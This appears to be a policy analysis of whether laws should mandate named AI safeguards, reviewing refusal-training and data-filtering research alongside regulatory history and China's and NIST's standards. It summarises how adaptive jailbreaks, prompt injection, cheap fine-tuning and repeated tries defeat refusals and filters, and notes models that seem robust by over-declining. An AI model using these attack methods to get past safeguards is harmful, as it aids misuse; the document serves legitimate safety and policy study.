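The scrubber case only partly supports critics of mandates. Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell studied the same industry in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005) and found little evidence that emissions trading produces more innovation than traditional regulation. Trading also let many plants switch to low-sulfur coal instead of buying scrubbers, which shrank the market for new designs. The 1979 rule effectively required a particular technology, but it also set a fixed removal percentage, which may have caused much of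 the harm to innovation.

Applied to AI, Popp's result suggests that if a law required refusal training, developers would keep researching refusals, looking for ways to meet the requirement while using less computing power and annoying fewer customers. Some of this research would be useful because it would reduce false refusals. But the law would give developers no reason to make refusals harder to defeat than it required.

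### Seat belts and airbags

Some named techniques have worked very well. Since January 1968, a US federal standard has required seat belts in new passenger cars. In a 2015 report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Charles Kahane estimated that belts had saved 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than all the other vehicle safety technologies in the study combined.

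The seat belt requirement has lasted more than half a century without keeping better protection out of cars. Carmakers added airbags, belts that tighten in a crash, and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring front airbags, which took full effect for cars in the 1998 model year. Kahane credited front airbags with saving 42,856 lives by 2012. Airbags work better with seat belts, so the belt requirement supported their use.

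Seat belts had several advantages that AI safeguards lack. Crashes do not adapt to seat belts the way attackers adapt to AI defenses. Regulators could count deaths and injuries every year and see which designs worked. Carmakers also had a reason to exceed the minimum, because the government began publishing crash-test ratings in the late 1970s and many buyers cared about them. An AI company's customers have no comparable rating for resistance to misuse, and most would gain little personally from stronger resistance.

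The history of airbags is less reassuring about tests. For years, a car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. Carmakers met that test with bags that inflated very forcefully. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, inflating airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or small adults and most in vehicles made before 1998. NHTSA allowed less forceful bags in 1997 and in 2000 added tests with dummies representing small women and children. The agency could fix the test fairly quickly because investigators could examine each crash and identify the cause.

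A legal requirement to use refusal training seems quite likely to become outdated, because attackers learn how developers comply with it, just as they learn how people comply with password rules. It seems less likely to displace other safeguards, because developers who use refusal training can still add classifiers, data filtering or anything else.

### Four versions of China's standard

The Chinese standard for generative AI services went through three earlier versions, and comparing the versions can show what a regulator changes as the technology develops. The national cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October 2023 and issued a revised version as a technical document in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization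 Administration of China issued a draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), in May 2024 and the final text in April 2025.

| Provision | October 2023 | February 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass marks for data, answers and refusals | 96%, 98%, 90%, 95% and 5% | Same | Same, but in a reference appendix | Same, with the 90% mark back in the main text |
| Updates to test questions | No schedule | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
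| Screening of users' inputs | "Safety testing", no method named | Keywords, classifiers and other means | Same | Same |
| Suspension of users who enter prohibited material | No rule | After three entries in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Provider sets the number |
| Explaining other measures with the same safety effect | Yes | Yes | No clause | No clause |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No mention | One sentence | No mention | No mention |

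None of the numbers changed across the four versions. The pass marks, the 5 percent limit on bad content from any data source, the minimum sample sizes and the 10,000-word keyword library all date from the first draft, which the committee published less than 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. It gave no reason for them in any version. A model that refused 95 percent of the sampled questions in 2023 would still pass in 2026, although models have become far more capable of giving dangerous help.

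The methods changed more. Screening inputs with classifiers entered the text in February 2024, and the final version added checks for backdoors (hidden behaviors an attacker has planted in a model) and rules for models that run on a user's device. Other provisions became less specific, including the rule on suspending users. The regulator seems able to update its list of techniques, though it seems to find adding a method easier than reconsidering a number.

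Eighteen months is a short time, and the committee may have kept the pass marks simply because companies could meet them and nobody objected. The influence of incumbents is also unclear from the documents. The February 2024 version lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies among its drafters, but the October 2023 draft, where the pass marks first appear, lists none.

The loss of the clause on alternative measures is the most important change for the lock-in argument. Under the first two versions, a provider that used a different measure with "the same safety effect" could describe it in its assessment report and submit proof that it worked. This was a weak deviation clause, because the provider still had to record that it did not conform to the provision, and under the February 2024 rules even one such result could reduce the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially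 met". But officials could still consider evidence for something better. The May 2024 draft dropped the clause. It also moved the detailed tests into an appendix for reference, which may have restored some of that flexibility, but it stated no procedure for using it.

The same draft removed the sentence on weapons, under which providers were to focus on risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence had no test attached, so removing it probably changed little in practice. But the final standard, which kept its numerical tests, no longer explicitly mentions the kinds of misuse that could kill the most people.

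### What NIST's commenters wanted from a list of safeguards

NIST published the first draft of its guidance on misuse in July 2024 and revised it within about six months, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. An agency can therefore update guidance quickly while it is still working on it. But NIST does not appear to have published another version since January 2025, so its list of safeguards is now nearly two years old.

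Several commenters wanted a longer list. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested adding data auditing, which can help developers find harmful material in their training data. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits, proposed adding the guidance and tools that developers give to companies building on their models. They also asked NIST to encourage developers to document how fragile their safeguards are, because a customer can weaken them by fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. Such documentation would work against freezing a named technique, since a company that has to write down a safeguard's weaknesses will find it harder to present that safeguard as sufficient.

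The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked how developers are supposed to know which of the listed safeguards reduce the risk. It proposed that researchers running uplift studies give different groups of participants versions of the same model with different levels of safeguards and compare the results. This would deliberately produce the kind of evidence that, for passwords, came by accident through a theft. If a listed safeguard made no difference, NIST would have a reason to remove it.

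In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new practice in which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they initially missed and why safeguards failed, and then update their methods. Developers could do this without waiting for NIST. But a statute that required a named technique would limit the benefit, because a developer that found the technique useless would still have to keep it.

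The Software & Information Industry Association was concerned instead that overly broad or unrealistic expectations could expose companies to undue legal risk. According to its summary of its comments on the first draft, it asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed on how to carry them out. It evidently worried that courts or regulators might treat voluntary advice as a minimum standard. If they did, companies would have a strong reason to adopt whatever NIST had listed, whether or not it was the best protection available.

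### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A legal minimum becomes a maximum when a company gains nothing by exceeding it, or loses something by doing so. Scrubbers before 1990 are an example of the first. Courts can also turn a minimum into a maximum. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a driver injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose which of several kinds of automatic protection to phase in. The court held, five to four, that a state-law duty to install airbags would conflict with that choice. The plaintiff therefore could not argue that Honda, which had met the federal minimum, should have done more.

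Congress had tried to prevent this by providing in the auto safety statute that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but Honda still won. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a suit over a rear seat that had only a lap belt, although federal rules permitted one there, because giving carmakers that choice had not been an important aim of the regulation. If an AI law named a safeguard, developers might likewise argue that the legislature had settled what a careful company must do, and they might not know for years whether a court agreed.

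A rule that sets minimum requirements can also discourage developers from working on risks it leaves out. In its March 2025 comments on NIST's second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed with NIST that developers should keep working on risks outside the document's scope. The problem is more serious for a Chinese provider preparing for an assessment, because its tests need not include any questions about pathogens.

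AI developers that exceed the minimum can end up refusing more harmless requests. The Chinese standard caps these false refusals, which limits how far a provider can go. Elsewhere, the limit comes from customers, who dislike being wrongly refused. Suppose a law required a classifier for dangerous biology questions but did not specify how well it had to work. The developer could choose the loosest of the three cutoffs in the earlier example. It would comply with the law and keep nearly all its customers happy, while still answering 30 of every 100 harmful questions.

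## How robust refusal training is

Refusals have become harder to defeat since 2024, but mainly in models that stay on a company's servers. Critics of mandates are therefore only partly right that refusal training is fragile.

### How developers train refusals

Developers usually begin by collecting harmful requests, pairing each one with a suitable refusal, and training the model to reproduce that refusal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on an example raises the probability of each token in the refusal, given the request and the refusal tokens before it.

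Developers next use preference training, which trains the model on ratings of its own answers. The raters may be people or another model applying written rules. Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so developers can cover many more situations this way. Raters can also mark down needless refusals as well as harmful help.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train that reasoning too. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to apply them in its reasoning. This gives the model a better chance of handling requests phrased in ways its training examples didn't cover.

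With GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI also changed the behavior it trains for. Its new method, "safe-completions", grades the safety of the answer instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI argued that yes-or-no refusals work poorly for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer can be harmless but a detailed one would help an attacker. It reported that GPT-5 was safer than an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use requests. If a law passed in 2024 had required "refusal training", it would have named a method that a leading developer partly replaced the next year. Whether the replacement complied would have depended on the law's wording.

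### Why refusals can be shallow

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers and left the rest nearly unchanged. This is the best-known explanation of why refusals fail.

Their method compares a model before and after safety training. At each position in an answer, it measures how far apart the two versions' predictions for the next token are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

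D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token x, q(x) is the probability that the original version gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the versions agree. If the original would open its answer with a refusal 1 percent of the time and the trained version 90 percent of the time, D is about 3.8, counting only two possibilities, a refusal and anything else. If, twenty tokens later, the trained version gives the most likely next word a probability of 99 percent and the original gives it 98 percent, D at that point is about 0.003.

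Training produces this shortcut because an answer that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help" nearly always continues as a refusal, both in ordinary writing and in the training examples. Once that opening is likely, the model already produces the rest of the refusal, so training has little left to correct. Qi and colleagues took a model without safety training and made refusal openings more likely in its first few tokens. That alone made it about as safe as a model with full safety training.

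A model whose refusals depend on how its answer opens can do well in tests before release and then fail when anything changes that opening. Its training examples rarely show an answer that starts to help with a harmful request and then stops. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. If that is right, the weakness extends beyond the opening, and models need training to recover at any point in an answer.

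Some later training does go deeper. *FalseReject* (2025) trained open-weight models on example answers that included structured reasoning. Across 1,000 refusals, the divergence stayed high beyond the first five tokens, well above the level in the developers' own versions of the models. The retrained models also resisted jailbreaks better. The dataset's main purpose was to reduce false refusals, so deeper training doesn't have to make a model more restrictive.

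*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It addresses this by training a model to write an explicit assessment before it answers, which spreads the divergence across the assessment and moves the peak to the point where the model commits to helping or refusing. This looks more robust than a stock apology, but a divergence curve only shows where training changed the model, and an attacker might still find a way to corrupt the assessment.

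Refusals also tend to depend on small parts of a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies, including one that traced safety behavior in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. In another, 5 percent of the neurons accounted for more than 90 percent of the safety effect, and in a third, changing a single neuron was enough to get past the refusals. These findings help people who have the model's weights but are of little use to someone who can only type into a chatbot.

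### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Static tests, which use fixed questions or known attacks, are easy to run and repeat, but developers often train on the same kinds of attack that the tests contain. An adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack to get past the defense.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose for each defense the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They used three kinds of automated attack, in which a program proposes an input, scores the result and tries again, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

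The tests used prompt injection against ten of the defenses and jailbreaks against the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

| Defense | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
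| RPO | Extra instructions, tuned by computer | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on adversarial examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on adversarial examples | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on adversarial examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check on the input | Every case tested |
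| MELON | Second run with a hidden prompt | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In static tests, attack success rates were as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

Of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers is the closest to refusal training, because it changes the model itself so that harmful answers break off. The adaptive attack defeated it on every request in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. This result covers only one method, and most of the study concerns a different threat, so the "above 90 percent" figure should not be read as the failure rate of refusals in general.

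The researchers also did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they considered a defense insecure if a cluster of rented computers could overcome it in a day. When they attacked classifiers, they let the attacking program see the classifier's confidence score, which an ordinary user would not see. The study's most convincing finding is that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks hardly predicts how well a defense would hold up against a determined attacker.

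Nasr and colleagues also point to a partial remedy from earlier work on image recognition. Training against attacks that a program kept optimizing during training made models robust, at least to the kinds of attack used, whereas training on a fixed set of attacks had failed.

### Results for current models

OpenAI has moved in that direction, and its results have improved. It tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals with the classifiers and other outside safeguards switched off. Half the attacks in its static test came from an automated attacker that had not generated any of the training data. In a harder, adaptive test, attackers could change strategy over several turns in response to the model's answers. Although these attackers differed considerably from the ones used in training, OpenAI found that Astra held up better than its predecessors.

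GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, followed in ChatGPT in October 2026. Bao Yilong's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article on the system card, reports that the model resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attackers had. Its safety score rose from 0.954 to 0.980 on requests involving severe biological and chemical threats, which means failures fell by more than half, and from 0.945 to 0.971 on dual-use requests.

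Anthropic's models show the same gap between static and adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues found, though static attacks succeeded less often than in their tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 attempts to disguise requests in well-known ways, of which at most 0.2 percent succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. The ones that worked changed the apparent context of a request instead of its wording, which makes them hard to catch with simple filters.

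The same study found that a model can look robust because it declines often. Suppose testers send the same 100 attacks to two models. Model A declines 80 and gives harmful help in 10 of the remaining 20. Model B declines 40 and gives harmful help in 15 of the remaining 60. A has the lower attack success rate, 10 percent compared with 15 percent. But when A doesn't decline, the attack works half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for B. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under one adaptive attack came from declining more often. A developer that later made such a model decline less to please its customers could lose most of the protection.

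Progress has also been uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that jailbreak resistance got worse in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2, and that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, describes a larger lapse. SecureBio tested the model on requests for help evading the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested before release had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem four days after it received access. A week later, before the public release, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request.

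The variants with full production safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so the lapse would probably not have exposed the public. But OpenAI had presumably trained the early variant to refuse dangerous requests, as it does with all its models, so an inspector who checked only for refusal training would have passed the variant. SecureBio found the problem with a fairly ordinary static test.

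The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined. For one leading system, an expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get answers on biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI attributes this fortyfold increase to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs, so refusal training alone does not explain it.

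AISI found the same unevenness among systems released at about the same time, and attributes it mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and in data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Safeguards were also much stronger for biology than for other subjects. A rule that simply required refusal training would not distinguish between the system that took ten minutes to break and the one that took seven hours.

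Models remained vulnerable to cyber misuse in 2026. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 system card that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

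### Fine-tuning and tamper resistance

All these results assume that the attacker can't alter the model. Refusal training is far weaker against an attacker who can fine-tune the model, because the dangerous knowledge is still there. Qi and colleagues link this weakness to shallow safety training, because when safety depends on the first few tokens of a response, the attacker has very little to undo.

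In a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents in fees. They also found that customers could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. In tests, AISI got past the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed ones. Only one person has to strip the refusals from an open-weight model, because that person can upload the altered copy for others to use.

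Researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training by an attacker. They usually simulate the attack while training the model and adjust the parameters until the attack achieves little. Other methods spread refusals across more of the answer or more of the model, so the attacker has more to remove.

Methods for making refusal training hard to remove have a poor record so far. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews them and concludes that the whole class fails against fine-tuning attacks that adapt to the defense and preserve the model's abilities. Such attacks broke two of the best-known methods, TAR and SEAM. The developers of a third, ART, reported that variants of the attack they had trained against still succeeded 49 to 68 percent of the time. A fourth, DDO, misleads the attacker about where in the model the refusals are, but the attack success rate rose back to 65 percent once the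 attacker searched again. Most of these defenses, like the twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second*, worked best against the attack their designers had in mind.

*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and tries to make what the model then produces deceptive. It is too early to know whether this defense will last longer than refusal training. A law that required only refusal training would give a developer no credit for trying this defense.

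The claim that refusal training is fragile is about as well supported as any in this debate when it concerns open-weight models. It is weaker for a well-defended model on a company's servers, because an attacker may need hours of expert work and the developer can respond.

### Repeated tries

Hosted models are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. China's national standard sets a pass mark of 95 percent on questions a model should refuse. Suppose a model just meets it, so that 5 percent of harmful requests succeed. If each try were independent, the chance of at least one success, 1 − 0.95ⁿ, would be 51 percent after 14 tries and 90 percent after 45, which someone could make in an afternoon.

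Real tries are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. The 5 percent is an average over many questions, and a model may fail on the same few every time. If one request in ten gets through half the time and the other nine never do, the average is still 5 percent. But an attacker who needs one particular answer and keeps asking the same way has only a 10 percent chance of ever getting it, whether they try 14 times or 45. Repetition achieves less than the formula predicts whenever some requests are harder to get through than others.

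Attackers can see which attempts came close, though, and change the next one accordingly. If the chance of success starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success in 14 tries is 82 percent, compared with 51 percent if it stays at 5. The starting figure may also be too low, because it comes from questions asked openly, and a competent attacker would begin with a more effective approach.

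Successful attempts to get around refusals are correlated, as failed ones are, and this probably matters most for weapons. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice would need help with many separate steps. If such a person needed 20 answers and each try had an independent 5 percent chance of success, getting them all would take 400 tries on average. That would give the company many chances to notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak may take a long time to find, but after it yields the first answer, the other 19 take little extra effort, and whoever finds it can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

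Companies can limit the number of attempts to get around refusals by suspending accounts, so refusals are more useful with monitoring than alone. An attacker running an open-weight model can try as often as the hardware allows, without being monitored.

### The case for refusals against casual misuse

Defenders of refusal training can accept most of this evidence and still want every model to have the training. Most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous will not spend seven hours on a jailbreak, and some will give up when the model declines. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of the 50,000 disguised requests, which suggests that familiar tricks copied from the internet now rarely work on the best-trained models. However, AISI found that other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even within a defended subject, some malicious requests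 got an answer without any jailbreak.

Models rarely give harmful answers in ordinary use, but this is limited evidence that refusal training is robust. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model, without its outside safeguards, write a new final answer to past ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 its policy on sexual content. These rates are low partly because most people never ask for anything harmful, and they cover problems much more common than weapons.

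Refusals have become less of a burden on users. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 handled harmful requests safely at a high rate while declining harmless ones about as rarely as any recent model. OpenAI reported that Astra had improved on both measures. Refusals also need no second program at run time, so they work on a phone as well as in a data center.

Training a model to give basic refusals costs developers less than making those refusals robust. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that search would have cost more than $1.4 million, not including the work of fixing what it found. A legal requirement to train models to refuse, without requiring the refusals to be robust, would cost developers little and add little protection because most already meet it.

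SecureBio gives another reason to keep refusals even when a company has good classifiers. Attackers may get past the classifiers, and companies switch them off for some trusted users, whose accounts attackers could gain access to. In either case, the model's own refusals are the main obstacle left.

AISI expects dangerous capabilities to become cheap and widely available eventually, whatever the leading companies do. It argues for safeguards in general because it thinks strong ones on the most capable and widely used systems can delay this, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. The delay may be short for cyber misuse, since AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

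## How robust data filtering is

Data filtering, unlike refusal training, is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights from the start. It generally withstands more fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining. But in tests so far, an attacker who had the filtered-out material could undo it with less than $100 of computing.

### How a filtering pipeline works

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, which is too many for people to read and too expensive to check with a large AI model. Developers can instead run a crude test on every document and a more careful one on those it flags.

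*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a data filtering pipeline that uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers related to biological threats. A simple program searched about 410 million documents for those terms. About 92 percent passed this test and went straight into the training data.

Documents containing two or more of the terms went to a small classifier, which scored each one from 0 to 1 and rejected those above a cutoff. Because the classifier processed only about 8 percent of the collection, the whole pipeline added less than 1 percent to the computing used for training. The team then trained models from scratch on the remaining text, repeating some of it to replace the volume removed.

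The team preferred removing too much to removing too little. It set the classifier's cutoff at about 0.01, and in one version it skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged. That version removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, whereas a classifier cutoff of 0.5 would have removed 0.9 percent.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To measure the effect of filtering, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Many of the answers are easy to guess, and always picking the longest option scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. It also ran a version in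 which the model never saw the options side by side.

| Filter | Threat-related biology, options shown | Threat-related biology, options hidden | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus the classifier in the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing with the options hidden and somewhat better with them shown, possibly because some questions still contained clues. Filtering did little harm to their general knowledge. However, the unfiltered model was also weak, because the team trained it only until it could answer half of the full question set, so it is hard to infer how much a filter would take away from a leading model.

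Anthropic found a smaller effect in an experiment it published the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, eliminating a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

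Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters is more worrying for anyone who wants to regulate them. In a test on synthetic documents, the best classifier was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions. But when they added it as a second stage to their pipeline, the filter slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. An inspector who judged filters by testing them on sample documents could have approved one that didn't work.

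### The cost of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology unchanged, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defense that Nasr and colleagues later defeated with a jailbreak.

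This protection looks much weaker when measured in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that a single fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect getting the data to be the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, but nobody knows how good it would have to be for the attack to work.

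Protein models lack even that protection, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The protein study trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering worsened their predictions about viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance. This cost roughly $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for the largest.

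The cost might therefore become an obstacle for much larger models. The study also measured how well models predict the properties of proteins, which falls short of designing a dangerous virus. Still, a law requiring developers of protein models to filter their data would achieve little unless governments also restricted access to the models or the sequences. The results are fairly encouraging for restricting sequences, because the models did not become good at predictions about a family of viruses without data on that family.

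### Removing words and confining knowledge

Document filters throw away whole documents because of a few sentences, and they miss some documents they should catch. Other methods try to correct both faults.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens from training data, rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. After document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. After token removal, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

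The two kinds of filter also differed in how well they resisted fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared them with RMU, an unlearning method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering had a much larger advantage over other safeguards, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the filter and the subject.

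Token removal also worked well with refusal training. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other requests.

Another group of methods lets the model train on the dangerous text but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. The developer reserves some parameters for, say, virology. Training on text labeled as virology changes mainly or only those parameters, and setting them to zero afterwards removes most of the knowledge. Unlabeled virology papers also tend to change the reserved parameters most, because those parameters already specialize in the subject. These methods therefore tolerate labeling mistakes that would let knowledge through an ordinary filter.

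In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this approach to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million after data filtering and 13 million after RMU. The approach needed about 6 percent more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. When half of the training data had no labels, the filtered models still did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training. Models with the modules deleted did only as well as one that had completed 60 percent. A developer could keep the virology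 module for vetted users and delete it before publishing the weights. But the study's fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the study is weak evidence of durability.

Filtering out a subject and also actively suppressing it during pretraining may be the most durable method so far. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER* with medical knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model. They needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone.

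### Models that can look things up

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

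This matters because many chatbots can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who could find a document with a search tool could also read it themselves, so the model would add little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a novice who wants to produce a virus, who may already have the papers and need help understanding them and working out why an experiment failed. The test doesn't settle whether a model would help this novice, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract.

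Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples they find by searching. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give classifiers more to detect. But the extra detection helps only while the company controls the service, because someone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool and leave out the classifiers.

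### Cyber skills and harmful attitudes

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts that appear in few documents, but cyberattacks rely much more on ordinary programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the availability of large training datasets has made AI systems particularly good at tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in public code. A developer could hardly remove all the data behind that skill and still have a useful programming assistant. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's suggestion that offensive cyber skill may be emerging as a byproduct of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

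The developer of the model Beam filtered for cyber misuse, excluding collections of exploits, malware source code and material on attackers' working methods (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The developer still rated the model's autonomous offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered version for comparison, we can't tell how much the filter reduced that ability, but it didn't eliminate it.

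Filtering also has a poor record against harmful attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model may need to understand toxic behavior to avoid it, but cannot easily reveal a precise scientific fact it never learned. If they are right, China's requirement to filter out "illegal and unhealthy" information, which includes discrimination and defamation, covers some content for which filtering works poorly.

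### When the filter is wrong

In one test, the blocklist from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the threat-related documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. A published sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A model trained without most of the documents that use such terms might do well on general exams but be of little help to a vaccine developer.

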